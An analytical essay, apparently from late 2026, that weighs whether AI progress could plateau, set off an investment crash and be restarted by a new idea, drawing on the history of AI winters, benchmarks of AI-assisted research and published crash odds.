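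The damage would also be delayed and prolonged. Large data centres take about two years to build, so compute would keep growing after a crash in 2027, and the projects that companies cancelled that year would be missing in 2029, perhaps after investors had regained confidence. The next large increase in compute might then take longer than the last because lead times are lengthening, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes.

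Still, a temporary slump would cause a limited delay. If spending halved for three years, the time horizon would grow only as much in those three years as it used to in 11 months, leaving AI about two years behind the old trend. If compute then returned to its former growth rate, AI would stay about two years behind. The seven-year delay in the projection based on OpenAI's plans comes from assuming that compute growth never recovers.

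A crash alone is therefore much more likely to slow progress than to stop it. Gains of four to six ECI points a year would still be progress, although they would feel like a plateau to anyone used to 14. Capabilities would stay flat for years only if the richest companies cut their spending by about 80% and kept it there while they could still afford much more, and if AI's help with research made up little of the loss. The companies would probably make and keep such deep cuts only if they had already concluded that more compute no longer produced better models, in which case the plateau would have come before the crash.

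## How AI research recovered from its earlier collapses

The two AI winters are the closest precedents for the whole four-step forecast, because people lost faith in the technology itself. Neither fits very well. In the 1970s the field kept growing despite the cuts. After the crash of 1987, the boom took about 25 years to return, and it was based on an idea older than the crash.

### The cuts of the 1970s

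In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh quotes this as typical of the period. American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation by 1966, when a committee found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the funding soon stopped.

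Neural networks ran into a mathematical problem. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s with US Navy money, had a single layer of adjustable weights between a simple camera and its outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on how little a single layer can do. Take a unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, which switches on when

w1 · x1 + w2 · x2 > θ

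A single threshold unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can't be made to switch on only when exactly one input is 1. Each weight would have to be greater than the threshold θ, and θ couldn't be negative, because the unit has to stay off when both inputs are 0. But two such weights add up to more than θ, so the unit would also switch on when both inputs are 1. A second layer solves the problem, but nobody knew how to train one.

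In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. Lighthill spent two months on the assessment, and the Council published it with other researchers' comments as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Its main technical criticism was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, it must search ten billion sequences to plan ten steps, and a computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead. Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about one narrow problem, and thought reading handwriting looked "completely out of reach".

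British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. But Haigh writes that the Council had commissioned the report specifically to justify cutting funding for the country's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. The report may therefore have served as an excuse for the cuts as much as it caused them.

The American cuts had more to do with the Vietnam War. Congress worried about military influence on universities, and between 1969 and 1973 it restricted the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to work with a direct military use. DARPA had also promised speech recognition research $3 million a year for five years from 1971, and planned to fund it for five more. One program, Harpy, came close to the target of recognising 1,000 words and may have exceeded it. But nobody had agreed beforehand exactly how to test the programs, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution*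 (1999), and DARPA cancelled the second five years.

Historians disagree about how much these setbacks hurt AI research. The National Research Council says that DARPA's funding for the three leading university laboratories hardly fell, although the agency demanded more tangible results. Haigh argues that there was no winter at all, citing the growth of SIGART, a professional group for AI, from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest rather than progress, and British research did suffer. Still, the 1970s are poor evidence that disappointing results can bring a whole field to a halt.

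AI research recovered through programs that used detailed expert knowledge, a method that was already working when Lighthill wrote. Dendral, which Stanford researchers began in 1965, used detailed knowledge from chemists to work out the structure of chemical compounds, and Lighthill praised it as an excellent example of successful work. Over the next decade researchers applied the same approach to medicine and other fields.

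Large-scale funding came back mostly because of Japan. In the early 1980s the Japanese government set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and reason. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, and DARPA with Strategic Computing, on which it spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 (Roland and Shiman, 2002, *Strategic Computing*). Fear of a foreign rival had led governments to fund the field again, though the method it restarted with was nearly 20 years old.

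### Expert systems and the crash of 1987

The programs that came out of this work, called expert systems, consisted of if-then rules and software to apply them. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote their knowledge down as rules, tested the rules on cases and asked the specialists about any mistakes. The most famous system, XCON, turned customers' orders for DEC computers into lists of compatible parts. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) reports that investment in expert systems had reached about $1 billion a year by 1985.

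Expert systems couldn't learn, so people had to keep rewriting them. A new product or a change in working practice could make old rules wrong, and a case slightly outside the rules could produce an absurd answer. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, and many had bought the software to rely less on scarce experts. Even a system that worked might save little. Senator points out that automating diagnosis didn't help doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

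The hardware market collapsed first. Most AI researchers programmed in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run it quickly. Manufacturers had built perhaps 7,000 of these Lisp machines by 1988. Companies such as Sun sold ordinary workstations to far more customers, and by 1987 some of those ran Lisp just as well for much less money. An industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. That part of the crash is weak evidence about the limits of AI, since customers could run the same kind of program on a cheaper machine.

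Government programmes were then cut back or ended. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its self-driving land vehicle, the showpiece of Strategic Computing. A new head of its computing office cut AI funding deeply, and the agency turned to high-performance computing. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Senator lists four leading expert-system companies of the 1980s, none of which still exists.

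Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had described nearly all of this in 1984. In his worst case, Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation failed within five years, start-ups closed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to get funding. Warnings like this can be right, even though those of the 2020s failed. McDermott based his on seeing that people expected far more of AI than it was likely to deliver, not on fitting a curve to data.

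### Better programs during the second winter

The crash of 1987 matches the first two steps of the forecast fairly well, because customers had found the limits of expert systems and then stopped paying for them. The third step, in which a later breakthrough restarts progress, matches less well. Money was short, and attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. But computers kept getting better at the tasks AI researchers had been working on.

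Speech recognition is the clearest case of this recovery. In 1984 IBM had a system that could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. In 1997 Dragon Systems released a program that took dictation on a personal computer with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Both used statistics about which words tend to follow one another instead of rules about language. IBM didn't think of its speech research as AI, so anyone who looked only at work called AI would have missed some of the field's best research. DARPA kept paying for speech research throughout the AI winter.

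Expert systems also survived. The National Research Council cites an estimate that more than 12,000 were in use in the late 1990s, and rule-based processing became a standard feature of database software. The second winter was much more a collapse of funding and reputation than a plateau in what computers could do.

### From backpropagation to AlexNet

The idea that eventually brought the money back appeared in 1986, at the height of the expert-systems boom. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in Nature on backpropagation, a way of training networks with several layers. The difficulty had been to work out how much each weight in an early layer contributed to a mistake in the final answer. Suppose a weight w affects a middle unit h, which affects the output y, which determines the error E. The chain rule of calculus gives

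∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂w

Each factor is easy to calculate if the units respond smoothly instead of switching abruptly on and off. The training program starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, reusing the factors it has already calculated. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

In 1986 backpropagation solved the problem raised in 1969, but it needed far more computing power and data than most researchers had. Its first well-known success was at Bell Labs, where researchers used examples from the US Postal Service to train networks to read handwritten digits. In 1996 NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. But recognising ten digits was a narrow task, and neural networks remained a minority interest for another 15 years.

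Neural networks then improved very quickly. In 2009 Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech-recognition system that a large company had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. It easily beat programs that used specialised methods developers had refined for years, and an investment boom followed.

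AlexNet still learned by backpropagation. It was a convolutional network, a design that looks for the same small features all over an image and that Yann LeCun had developed long before. The bigger change was in scale. The web had let researchers collect more than a million labelled photographs, and graphics chips made for video games offered cheap computing power.

If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012. A training run that took a week in 2012 would have taken about 157 years on equally expensive hardware in 1986. New ideas also mattered, because AlexNet's competitors had the same photographs and could have bought the same chips. AlexNet combined several techniques that Hinton's group had worked out in the meantime. But the central idea had been available for 26 years, and most of the wait seems to have been for hardware and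 data.

The table measures the gaps, taking 1983 and 2012 as the years when large-scale funding began to return.

| | First winter | Second winter |
|---|---|---|
| Idea behind the recovery | 1965 (Dendral) | 1986 (backpropagation) |
| Collapse | 1973 | 1987 |
| Recovery | 1983 | 2012 |
| Years from collapse to recovery | 10 | 25 |
| Years from idea to recovery | 18 | 26 |

In both winters, the important idea came before the collapse and didn't prevent it. This is evidence against the view that researchers respond to a collapse by finding a breakthrough that restarts progress, though two cases are too few to establish how long a winter normally lasts. The second winter may have helped neural networks a little, since Haigh thinks that loss of faith in the older methods made room for others.

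### Whether another winter is possible

AI no longer depends on a few government officials. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a change from mostly academic research funded by government to mostly commercial work funded by investors. Customers pay as well. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

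The field is also far bigger than it was in the 1980s. Senator counted eight papers with "expert" in their titles at the main American AI conference in 1980, and 264 with "large language model" or its abbreviation in 2025. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than 80 times the estimate for expert systems in 1985, although the two figures don't cover quite the same things.

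Some people think these differences rule out another winter. In *The end of the winters*, Fenollosa (2025) argues that earlier busts left researchers with mostly useless programs, whereas today's models would stay valuable for decades even if they never improved further. Fenollosa expects that if money ran out, researchers would work on making models smaller and more efficient, and that the worst outcome would be an "AI autumn".

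The usefulness of current AI models is a convincing reason to expect people to keep using them, but a much weaker reason to expect investment to continue. Expert systems were useful too. XCON saved DEC a lot of money, and thousands of other systems stayed in service for years, but investors still abandoned the industry because they had expected much more. Current models are useful to far more people and don't need staff to write every rule by hand. That should keep revenue coming in, but it doesn't guarantee money for new data centres or ever-larger training runs.

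A fall could also do far more damage now that AI is more widely used. Few people outside computing would have noticed the end of the Lisp-machine industry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning from Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash as severe as the dot-com bust could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth and $15 trillion belonging to foreign investors. American utilities also plan to spend $1.4 trillion on electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, partly for data centres, and households could end up paying for unneeded power lines.

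These arguments are compatible, because one is about whether AI would survive and the other is about how much investors could lose. If corporate investment fell by 80% from its 2024 level, about $50 billion a year would remain, roughly 17 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. That would pay for a great deal of research. A long decline in which people avoid the label "AI", as they did in the 1990s, looks very unlikely while so many people use the technology.

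The most plausible cause of such a decline may be political. Senator worries that companies racing one another could release systems whose risks they don't understand and cause a disaster with major loss of life or money. Governments might then impose sweeping restrictions, and research funding could disappear even if the technology was still improving.

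## How soon a new idea could restart progress

The forecast requires a long wait between the plateau and the breakthrough. If researchers replaced the present methods within a few months of a plateau, there would be no slow years, and investors might not have time to panic. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander argued that the wait could well be short. He was responding to people who conclude that artificial general intelligence must be far away because they think language models can never reach it. He made two arguments about timing, which imply very different waits before progress restarts.

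### How long until another transformer

The first argument lists six landmark discoveries on the way to current models. The earliest is neural networks, in the 1950s, and the table shows the other five. Alexander applies Lindy's law to the time since each discovery, so the median wait equals the time elapsed. The post gives figures only for the transformer and deep learning. The other rows use the same formula, which gives a 25% chance that the wait ends within a third of the time elapsed.

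| An advance as large as | Date | 25% chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander argues that even someone who thinks general intelligence needs another idea as big as the transformer should allow a 25% chance of it by 2029. That is a fair reply to people who assume it is many decades away. But the timing of a restart depends at least as much on the median wait, and a median of nine years supports the forecast of a long gap. Under the rule, the median wait also grows as time passes without such an idea. If a plateau began in 2028 and nothing as big as the transformer had appeared by then, the median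 wait would be another 11 years.

The choice of row affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation. Someone who thinks another advance like reasoning would end a plateau gets a median of 20 months, while someone who thinks the last really fundamental idea was backpropagation, which dates from 1986 and isn't on Alexander's list, gets 40 years.

Lindy's law is also a strange rule for discoveries, because it implies that the next one is most likely just after the last. A simpler assumption is that discoveries arrive at a constant average rate. If only deep learning and the transformer count, the 16 years since 2010 have produced two, or one every eight years. At that rate, the chance of another is 31% within three years and 50% within five and a half. Including human feedback and reasoning doubles the rate and raises the three-year chance to 53%. Starting the count in the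 1950s, without those two smaller advances, lowers the three-year chance to about 16%.

All these figures depend on the date of the last landmark, which we may not know. People recognise a landmark by what it led to, and in 2018 few would have listed the transformer beside deep learning. The next landmark may already be in a paper that hardly anyone has followed up.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

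Alexander argues that the gaps between advances in a field tend to stay about the same, even if researchers find the easy ideas first, because fields also gain researchers over time. He also says that AI has gained researchers unusually fast.

That reply is weakest in the situation the forecast describes. Suppose each landmark takes four times as much research as the one before, and the field's yearly research effort quadruples every seven years. Landmarks then arrive every seven years. If a crash stops the effort from growing just after one of them, the next takes about 15 years, even if the effort doesn't fall. AI systems that do research could make up some of the missing growth.

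Progress might not have to wait for a breakthrough, though. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what could follow human-level AI, attributes past efficiency gains mostly to the accumulation of many small changes, and less to breakthroughs like the transformer. That conflicts with the estimate that two innovations supplied most of the measured gains up to 2023. If the report is right, the field would still advance without a breakthrough, and there might be no plateau for one to end.

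They consider true paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely on any row of the table.

### The ideas that people already have

Alexander's second argument makes the calculation unnecessary. He argues that frontier developers already have proposals for new paradigms but won't risk pursuing them while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, there would be "a few months of confusion" while they tried the proposals, and then scaling would resume where it had left off. Genewein and colleagues also expect paradigm shifts to come in response to hitting a ceiling.

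The argument needs at least one of those proposals to be good. Four have well-known advocates.

**World models.** Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional network, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs in Paris. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end because they don't learn how the physical world behaves. In lecture slides published by French Tech Journal (2026), LeCun argues that a generative model has to predict every detail, which doesn't work for noisy, continuous data such as video. For example, nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, so a model that tries to do so wastes computation.

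LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the present scene x and the later scene y into short lists of numbers, and a predictor tries to get from one list to the other, given an action a. Training reduces

‖ Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y) ‖²

The encoder can omit the leaves, since the model only has to predict its own summary of the later scene. But an encoder can also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same summary, in which case it learns nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to penalize summaries that carry little information. Once the predictor works, the system can plan by trying out actions in the model and choosing those whose predicted result is closest to a goal.

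AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia and Samsung, according to IBM. Its results are still modest. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle that supported the method's training target but found current models brittle. In September, an AMI Labs vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

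Other groups have gone further with related designs. In November a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which takes a scene and a written description of an action and generates a video of what might happen next. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the model predicts changes in an internal summary, as JEPA does, but then reconstructs the picture so that people can compare it with reality. Such models could matter a lot for robots, but it is less clear how they would restart progress in mathematics, software or office work, where language models now do best.

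**Better generalisation.** Ilya Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field is now returning to research. He thinks more compute will still help but probably won't bring another leap like those of the past decade. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that his main complaint about current models is that they generalise far worse than people. A person can learn a skill from a few examples and use it in an unfamiliar setting, while a model may need thousands.

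Sutskever hasn't said publicly how to fix this. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company he co-founded in 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*) but had published no research by August 2026. Late that month, investors and commentators hinted that its first model was near, and one passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Such rumours are very weak evidence, especially when they come from shareholders.

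**Hybrid systems.** Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A rule for adding two numbers works even for numbers nobody has added before, whereas a network that has learned from examples may fail on unusual ones. This candidate has produced the most so far, because developers have partly adopted it. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced in a single batch, many of them written out in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. In these, a symbolic program checks what the neural network proposes. The easiest gains from Marcus's idea may therefore already be in today's models. Marcus would probably answer that calling an outside checker is much shallower than building symbols into the model itself.

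**Brain-like learning.** Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks general intelligence will come from a system that keeps changing its own connections as it gains experience. Language models begin as imitators of human text. According to readers discussing Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, Byrnes argues that nobody can turn an imitator into a continual learner. To imitate someone through a year of study, a model with fixed parameters would have to reproduce every change the study made to that person's brain, using only its notes and the text in front of it.

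Some of those readers object that developers no longer rely on imitation alone, since reinforcement learning lets a model improve on its own attempts. Byrnes doubts that this later training can be modified into real continual learning. Genewein and colleagues see continual learning as an evolution of the present paradigm, and one that many researchers are already working on. Byrnes's argument is still theoretical, and no large system has yet been built to support it. If Byrnes is right, restarting progress would require training models differently from the start, and developers could reuse less of what they have.

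None of the four has released a general-purpose model that rivals those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it is hard to be confident that a replacement is ready. But this is weak evidence about the companies that work in secret, and neural networks had not matched the leading methods in 2008 either.

Researchers also began looking for new ideas before scaling had failed. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 research laboratories that were founded over two years and raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them had anything to sell. The $23 billion is small beside the spending on data centres, but it pays for a lot of experiments. Those experiments support Alexander's argument, because they will leave more half-developed ideas to try when a plateau comes. But able people have worked on several of these ideas full time for years and haven't yet beaten the language models, which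 weakens the argument.

### From an idea to a working product

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Alexander thinks most of those five years went to scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier developer willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

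This is only partly convincing. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, three years after the transformer, and released ChatGPT more than two years after that. In between, it learned to train models on human feedback, which Alexander's list counts as a separate landmark. Bigger data centres in 2017 might have saved much of the first three years, but developers would still have had to learn how to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. They know how to do that now, and they have customers waiting, so the second delay should also be somewhat shorter next time.

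Reasoning models were developed much faster. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, and its first product, o1, came out ten months later. But o1 added to an existing kind of model. Replacing that kind of model would require small experiments, then larger ones to see whether the new kind kept improving with scale, then a full training run and months of further training. Even for an idea that works the first time, one or two years seems a more realistic guess than a few months.

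Alexander also expects a new paradigm to start from the level where language models stop. But new methods are often worse at first than the mature ones they later replace, so a developer might have to spend heavily on a model that is less capable than its existing product. After a crash, it would be harder to persuade the board to approve that spending.

Today's data centres would suit some new methods better than others. AI chips are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which almost any neural network needs, so LeCun's world models could run on them. Those models might lack data, though, since they have to learn from video and records of actions. Symbolic search branches unpredictably, so it often runs better on ordinary processors. Genewein and colleagues also mention brain-inspired and analog hardware as possible directions, and most existing chips would be of little use for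 those. Chipmakers would have to design new ones and perhaps build new factories, which would again mean waiting several years.

Continual learning could make models more expensive to serve. Millions of customers share one set of parameters today, which keeps the service cheap. If a model learned separately at each company, the developer would have to store and run many versions. One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that each company might also have to start over whenever the developer released a better base model. Storing only each company's changes to the parameters would cut the cost, but somebody would have to make that work first.

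### What AI systems could add to the search

In the forecast, models stop improving, but people can still use them to look for the next breakthrough. Researchers did not have this advantage in earlier AI slumps, and it is a strong reason to expect a shorter wait.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer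 was 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff.

A search like this also requires skill in designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data for pre-training. The model or human expert being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

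The score is the computing time the expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half the expert's compute. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a person. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results, ignoring compute, had doubled every 14.6 months.

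If the models stopped improving at that level, a laboratory that had relied on people to design its experiments would get a one-off gain equivalent to having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, that gain would make up for about seven months of lost growth. Models that had stopped improving would speed up the search for a new idea by some fixed factor, but they couldn't start a feedback loop.

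Even the factor of 2.3 may be too high for real research, because the problems all had clear scores and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the scores of the two models they tried fell by about half relative to the experts' scores, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. On the other hand, a laboratory could spend far more than $282 on each attempt.

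### Good experiments and new ideas

Finding a new paradigm takes more than designing good experiments on a problem that someone else has chosen, and TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality. Most used standard recipes or combined published parts, some changed a part, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs also contained no new components.

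That result sounds worse than it is, because the human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 72% were combinations of known parts and 8% changed a part. Anyone is unlikely to invent a paradigm in forty hours on one chip. Big advances can also look unoriginal when broken into their parts. AlexNet combined known techniques, and so did reasoning models, which combined reinforcement learning with step-by-step answers.

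A more direct test is to let agents choose their own questions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments as a start on new research. A separate agent then tried to run all 415 experiments. AI reviewers judged that about two thirds of them built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. Of the proposals, 44% matched obvious follow-ups that models had listed after only reading the paper. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in its appendix.

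This matters because a million copies of one model may search much more narrowly than a thousand people who disagree with each other. Kanke's test favours small steps, though, since it gave each agent one paper to start from and limited experiments to 45 minutes. It also had no human group for comparison. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the less obvious experiments, so the sameness is worse in some models than in others.

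Models also seem weaker at judging ideas than at testing them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. But agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of the ability to recognize a breakthrough, since most experts in 2005 would have rated neural networks poorly.

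OpenAI staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the pre-training researchers said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was human but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. In the forecast, however, the models stop improving, so people might keep that lead as long as the plateau lasts.

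Low cost could make up for some of this poor judgement. At $282 an attempt, $10 million pays for about 35,000 attempts, enough to try many neglected papers that no researcher would spend a month on. Attempts might cost even less after a crash, when chips are idle. This would work best for ideas that show some promise on a single chip. Small tests can wrongly reject other ideas, and agents running them in the 1990s would probably have rejected neural networks.

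## How likely the whole sequence is

To find the chance that several things happen in order, multiply the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. For this forecast that means

P(whole sequence) = P(plateau) × P(crash after it, given the plateau) × P(restart by a new idea, given both)

The middle term is the chance that a plateau, once begun, would cause a crash. It is easy to confuse with the chance of a crash from any cause, which can be very different. Each term also needs a deadline, because over a long enough period some plateau is almost certain. Suppose that the plateau has to begin by the end of 2030 and last at least two years, which covers the slow years. The crash has to come within two years of the plateau's start, and the new idea within ten years of the crash.

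| | Sceptic of present methods | Believer in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 50% | 8% |
| Crash after it | 60% | 50% |
| Restart by a new idea | 60% | 40% |
| Whole sequence | 18% | 1.6% |

These inputs are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. The sceptic thinks that language models lack something essential and that investors are paying for a general intelligence they won't get. The believer expects developers to keep finding new sources of gains, and thinks that if progress did stall, cheaper chips and many small improvements could revive it without a breakthrough.

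Most of the gap between the two results comes from the different estimates for the plateau. If the believer accepted the sceptic's figure for the plateau and changed nothing else, the believer's result would rise from 1.6% to 10%. Accepting only the sceptic's figure for the crash would raise it to 1.9%, and accepting only the figure for the restart would raise it to 2.4%. So even a good argument about AI companies' debts would barely change the answer for somebody who doesn't expect a plateau.

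### Why the forecast seems likelier than it is

A story in which the models stop improving, investors panic and funding dries up until somebody has a better idea can't be more likely than its first step alone. It sounds plausible because each step explains the next, and people often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Extra details lower the odds further. If the sceptic adds that the better idea will be a world model, and gives that one chance in four, the probability drops from 18% to 4.5%.

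Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario AI 2027, discusses this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. Lifland accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, and recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AI develops. Lifland also describes the opposite mistake. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely event every month will never include it, even though it has an 84% chance of happening within five years. A forecast of smooth progress until 2031 is therefore also a detailed story, because it assumes that nothing drastic happens in any of those months.

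The order of events can also mislead people. Suppose the slide in AI shares resumes in 2027 because of interest rates and debt, companies then build fewer data centres, and models improve slowly until somebody has a new idea in 2031. Many people would say the forecast had come true, even though the technology still had room to improve when investors left.

After an early crash, a later plateau would also do less damage to share prices, because investors who have already lost half their money expect less. If the sceptic gives a 30% chance that a crash comes first, and assumes no second crash, the middle term falls from 60% to 42% and the probability of the whole sequence falls to about 13%.

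### Published odds of a crash

Forecasters have put very different odds on an AI crash, and none of the odds below require a plateau first. One of the lowest figures comes from *The prospect of an AI winter*, an older forum post. The highest comes from Remmelt, a forum writer who wants to restrict AI companies, in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*. Remmelt also made a bet with a trader called Marcus (not Gary Marcus), which Remmelt and Marcus describe in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. The others are from two sites where users trade on predictions, in Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* and Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?*

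| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The prospect of an AI winter* | undated | Yearly world investment in AI falls by at least half, by 2030 | 5% |
| Remmelt | 2025 | AI investment and AI shares both fall far and stay down for three months, by August 2029 | 70% |
| Remmelt and Marcus | about mid-2025 | Revenue falls below set levels at two of three AI companies, by the end of 2026 | 25% (Remmelt), 4% (Marcus) |
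| Polymarket | 2026, apparently after May | Three of six signs of a downturn appear within 90 days, by the end of 2026 | 12% |
| Manifold | undated | Big technology shares fall by 15% or 20%, depending on the measure, in 2026 | 25% |

Much of the spread comes from definitions. Investment would have to fall much further to halve over a year than to count as a "large" drop lasting three months. Remmelt's estimate for the same event and deadline has also changed, rising from over 80% to over 90%, falling to 40% after technology leaders gained influence in Washington, and then rising in stages to 70%. Remmelt separately guessed a 40% chance of a crash within a year, but would have given a lower figure if a crash were judged by a few precise measures.

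The bet shows what can go wrong even when people choose precise measures. Remmelt risked $5,000 to win $25,000, so the break-even probability was 5/(5 + 25), or about 17%. Remmelt would win if two of three things happened: OpenAI's yearly revenue was below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's was below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in a quarter. By late 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about 30 times its threshold, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost, despite the autumn's fall in AI shares. Remmelt expected a crash to hit investment and leave subscription revenue mostly intact. Such a crash could have met only the Nvidia condition, so Remmelt could have been right about the crash and still lost the bet.

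The two trading sites could reach opposite verdicts on the autumn of 2026. Polymarket lists these six signs, of which three must appear:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their record;
- a fund of semiconductor shares closes 40% below its record;
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy;
- another company buys OpenAI;
- the rental price of an H100 chip stays at or below $1 an hour for five days;
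- shares in one of five big hardware suppliers close 50% below their record.

Nvidia came close in late November, when its shares were 48% below their high for the year. On Manifold, a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 within three months is enough if major financial media blame a bursting AI bubble. The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 18% in under seven weeks. A Wall Street Journal columnist wrote that a "mini-bubble" had burst, but whoever resolves the Manifold question will have to decide whether a mini-bubble counts.

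A trader on Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* complained about this kind of vagueness, asking whether a two-month fall of 34% in Nvidia and OpenAI would count, or whether the whole industry had to lose half its value for six months or more. The trader wrote that such details "really change the resolution probability".

In *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), Jasper Jackson, managing editor of the news site Transformer, predicted that the bubble would deflate or "actually pop" that year, but he set no threshold for either. He thought AI progress was still impressive but that profits would come too slowly for investors. One sign was OpenAI's reported valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its yearly revenue.

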